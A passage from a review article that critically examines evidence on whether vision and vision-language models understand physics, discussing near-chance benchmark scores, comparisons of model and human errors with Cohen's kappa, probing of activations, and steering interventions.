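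| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| InternVL-4B | 46.9 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet conclude that models often get the right answer through shortcuts, without perceiving the scene properly or understanding the physics. But the scores are so close to chance that most of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Suppose a model works out 10% of the clips and guesses on the rest. It will score 55%, and 45 of every 55 correct answers will be guesses. Suppose it also passes the checks on half of the clips, including all those it worked out. Its accuracy will be 60% when it passes and 50% when it fails, a gap of only ten points even though it passed the checks on every clip it understood. The gap for o1 on the physics checks is 11.5 points, about as large as one could expect at this level of accuracy. GPT-4o's gaps of about two points suggest a weak link between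 the checks and its answers, although lucky passes on the checks would also narrow them.

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet also report that GPT-4o passed all five checks on only 20.6% of the clips it predicted correctly. This figure means little without the same figure for the clips it got wrong. Some groups in their CLEVRER analysis are also tiny. One of InternVL-4B's scores appears to be one correct answer out of 18, judging by the percentages.

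All six models are old, and the same checks would be more informative for a model that scores 80% or 90%. *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) applied a related method to stronger models, mostly with textbook-style diagrams. Each model had to describe the initial situation, the change and the result before answering. A program then looked for errors in the description, such as a net force to the right with an acceleration to the left. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of the questions correctly, but 18% of those correct answers came with an invalid description. The share was 24% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Human annotators confirmed only 84% of the errors the program flagged, so some of these were false alarms. A written description is also not a record of how the model computed its answer, so a model may reach an answer by a sound method and describe it badly.

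Bourigault also gave the models correct descriptions of the initial state and the change, to find which step caused the errors. The correct initial state raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2 points, and adding the correct change raised it by another 19, so predicting the change seems to have been its main difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9 points with the correct initial state and another 13 when the correct change was added. Bourigault suggests that the supplied text disrupted how the model checks its work. Mistakes or omissions in that text would also lower accuracy, and would make the GPT-4o result less reliable too.

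### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two systems with the same score may fail on different clips. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, compared V-JEPA 2 with people on all 1,200 Physion test clips. They left the encoder unchanged and used about 8,000 training clips to train eight classifiers on its output, varying only the random starting values. The classifiers averaged 73.2%, while people averaged 74.2%, slightly above the 71% in the original Physion study.

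The eight classifiers' majority answer nevertheless differed from that of about 100 people on 26.4% of the clips. When Li and colleagues randomly split the people into two halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8%.

Li and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa (κ), the chance-adjusted measure used in the block-tower experiments:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers "yes". κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. V-JEPA 2 and people agreed on 73.6% of clips, and chance agreement was about 49%, so κ is (0.736 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.48. Between the two halves of the crowd, κ is 0.91.

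Even with a κ of 0.48, V-JEPA 2 and people may share many mistakes. If they made errors independently at these accuracies, they would disagree on about 39% of clips, well above the actual 26.4%. Some researchers calculate κ from whether each answer is correct instead of from the answer itself. By that measure, V-JEPA 2 and people would score about 0.3, assuming that the majority votes were about as accurate as the averages. *LAION-C* (2025), an image classification benchmark, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, so V-JEPA 2's errors don't differ from people's by an unusual amount.

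The similar averages hide large differences between scenarios. The table also includes DINOv2, an encoder that processes each frame separately. The scores are in per cent:

| Scenario | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 75.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Contain | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Support | 80.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
| Collide | 83.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
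| Drop | 69.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Drape | 60.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 57.5 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
| Roll | 75.9 | 74.6 | 87.7 | −11.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the models do well when the visible layout is enough to predict the outcome, and badly when the outcome depends on a chain of later events. Dominoes fits this account, since V-JEPA 2 scored barely higher than an encoder that cannot follow motion. Link fits less well, because Li and colleagues treat it as a geometric problem when explaining V-JEPA 2's lead over people, but as one that depends on motion when explaining DINOv2's low score. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from Roll, because some of its clips are sensitive to how the simulator draws a ledge.

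On clips that most people got wrong, V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4% and people scored 30.7%. Random guessing, at about 50%, would also beat people on clips selected for their mistakes, so the model's higher score is not evidence of better physical reasoning.

The 4.8% figure makes people look more alike than they are, because a vote by half the crowd averages out individual noise. Suppose each person has a 65% chance of answering "yes" to a clip. Two people will give the same answer only about 55% of the time, but two groups of 50 will reach the same majority about 96% of the time. It is fairer to compare one person with the rest. *HumanVQA* (2026) did this for general questions about images, calculating κ from whether answers were correct. A single participant's agreement with the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.63 depending on the viewing conditions, while the best models reached about 0.4 with the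 human consensus. This method would probably also narrow the gap on Physion.

The result also depends on the classifiers. They scored 90.6% on their training clips, 17 points more than on the test, so they had learned details that did not apply to the test. Another classifier on the same encoder might make different mistakes, and so might a vision-language model that answers in words.

Even a real difference from human judgement may not be a weakness, because an exact simulator would get every clip right and still disagree with the human majority wherever that majority is wrong. On about a tenth of Physion's clips, no more than a third of people were right, so a perfect system would differ from the majority on at least those. A comparison on Physion's own clips also cannot show whether V-JEPA 2's method carries over to new scenes. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Physion++, where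 V-JEPA 2 scored 70.4% and disagreed with people on 50.1% of clips. They treat this as further evidence of a different strategy, but disagreement would also be near 50% if people's majority answers were close to random.

### What a probe measures

Researchers can also look for physical information inside a model. They show it videos labelled "possible" or "impossible" and record the activations h, the numbers that one of its layers produces. They then train a probe on some of the videos and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

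p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, not the model. If the probe does well on the test videos, the activations contain something that separates possible from impossible events in those videos.

In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) used probes to investigate why vision-language models did so badly on GRASP. They tested nine open models and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. None averaged above 54% when asked whether a video was plausible, while people scored about 80%. Yet a probe on InternVL2.5-78B's vision encoder, which processes the frames before the language model receives them, reached 85.0%. The best probe results were 80.2% for the LLaVA-OneVision models and 70.8% for Qwen2.5-VL.

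For all nine open models, probes did worse on the language model's final layer than on the vision encoder, even when the prompt spelled out what would make each kind of event implausible. Probes on the final layer still beat chance, so it had retained some of the information. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to use what the vision encoder supplies. Poor visual perception in general is an unlikely explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 99.7% on simple questions about colour, shape and movement.

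The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on about 3,300 labelled videos from the same 16 scenes used in the test, whereas the models had no such training. A probe could therefore learn a separate visual cue for each scene. In a video where a ball stops in mid-air, for example, it could learn that a round patch high in the last frame means "impossible". The models' averages also obscure some success, since InternVL2.5-78B answered correctly 97.7% of the time on one scene about gravity and support. On IntPhys 2, where the scenes vary more, probes on both the vision encoders and the language models performed at chance.

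### Physical information or visual cues

Punzo and colleagues got better results on IntPhys 2 with dedicated video encoders. They compared encoders that predict representations, encoders that reconstruct missing pixels, and a video generator. Larger models were not consistently better, and the information was usually easiest to extract from the middle or later layers.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe on V-JEPA solved 47.5% of plausibility pairs from Minimal Video Pairs, a probe with extra layers solved 87.7%, and one that could also compare different parts of the video solved 95.0%. The encoder may hold the information in a complicated form, or the stronger probes may be doing some of the reasoning themselves. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, discusses the risk that a complex probe may find features that the original network does not use.

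Punzo and colleagues therefore ran several controls. When they trained the strongest probes on scrambled labels, the share of solved pairs fell to between 9% and 17%, so the probes could not succeed just by being flexible. This control does not show that the cue the probes normally learn is physical.

With the frames of the test videos in random order, V-JEPA's probe still solved about 72% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, and V-JEPA 2.1's result on IntPhys 2 did not change. These probes must rely partly on cues that do not depend on the order of events. Some of these cues are legitimate, since a ball that is red in some frames and blue in others has changed colour whatever the order. But a probe that judges a trajectory equally well from shuffled frames is not using the motion.

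In another control, Punzo and colleagues repeated a single frame for the whole clip. V-JEPA's pair score fell to about 11%, so the probe must often have given both clips in a pair the same answer. A frozen video looks unlike the training videos, so this control does not rule out reliance on cues visible in single frames.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed the layers of V-JEPA 2 for information about whether an event is physically possible. On the original IntPhys, the probes scored close to chance on the early layers, rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined again towards the output. The direction of motion became readable at about the same depth. A physics engine would use direction to judge whether an event is possible, but the activation patterns for direction and possibility barely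 overlapped. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine with reusable quantities.

They also blocked the connections between nearby parts of the video in those layers. Blocking connections across time lowered the plausibility probe's score from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The plausibility signal therefore depends on combining neighbouring frames. Physical understanding would require this, but so would detecting sudden changes. The possible and impossible versions of an IntPhys video differ at a single breakpoint, and an object that vanishes there also changes the pixels abruptly unless a screen hides the object.

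Probes often cannot separate a property from a feature that correlates with it, such as a tower's stability from the few pixels that predict it in the block-tower pictures. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from language, where a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words. Testing a probe on scenes where the correlation fails, such as a stable tower that looks lopsided, would help to show what the probe has learned.

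### Whether the model uses the information

Information can also remain in the activations without affecting the answer. It may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The clearest example comes from questions about layout. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's position, then replaced the picture with a plain grey one. The scores are in per cent, with a chance level of 50%:

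| Direction | Probe | Answers with picture | Answers with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The probe did best on "above or below", but the picture made no difference to the model's accuracy on those questions. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "above". That habit would not explain the probe's score of 94%, but the names of the objects might, since a lamp is usually above a table. For "in front or behind", the model used the picture but tended to give the opposite of the correct answer.

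Liao and colleagues then strengthened the "above or below" signal inside the model, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, so it must have worked mainly by changing how the model answers without visual evidence. The improvement is therefore not proof that the model had visual knowledge it was failing to use.

In other cases, models do use what a probe can find. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the internal information about the order of coloured squares while keeping the colours the same, and the models' answers changed accordingly. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten open models which quarter of a picture an object was in. They then changed the activations for the object's name to

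h + α(C_target − C_source)

where C_source is the average activation for objects in the true quarter, C_target is the average for a different quarter, and α sets the size of the change. In all ten models, this moved answers towards the new quarter more often than a random change of the same size, by up to 33 percentage points. It worked only in the middle and later layers, although the information was already present earlier. Wang and Xu usually set α to 5, which is five times the normal difference between the two averages, so the experiment shows that position can influence the answer but not how much it normally does.

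The same kind of intervention could test the explanation Ballout and colleagues propose. Researchers would shift a model's activations from "possible" towards "impossible" and check whether its answer changes. Repeating this on scenes that were not used to find the shift would also show whether the signal is more than a cue specific to one set of videos.
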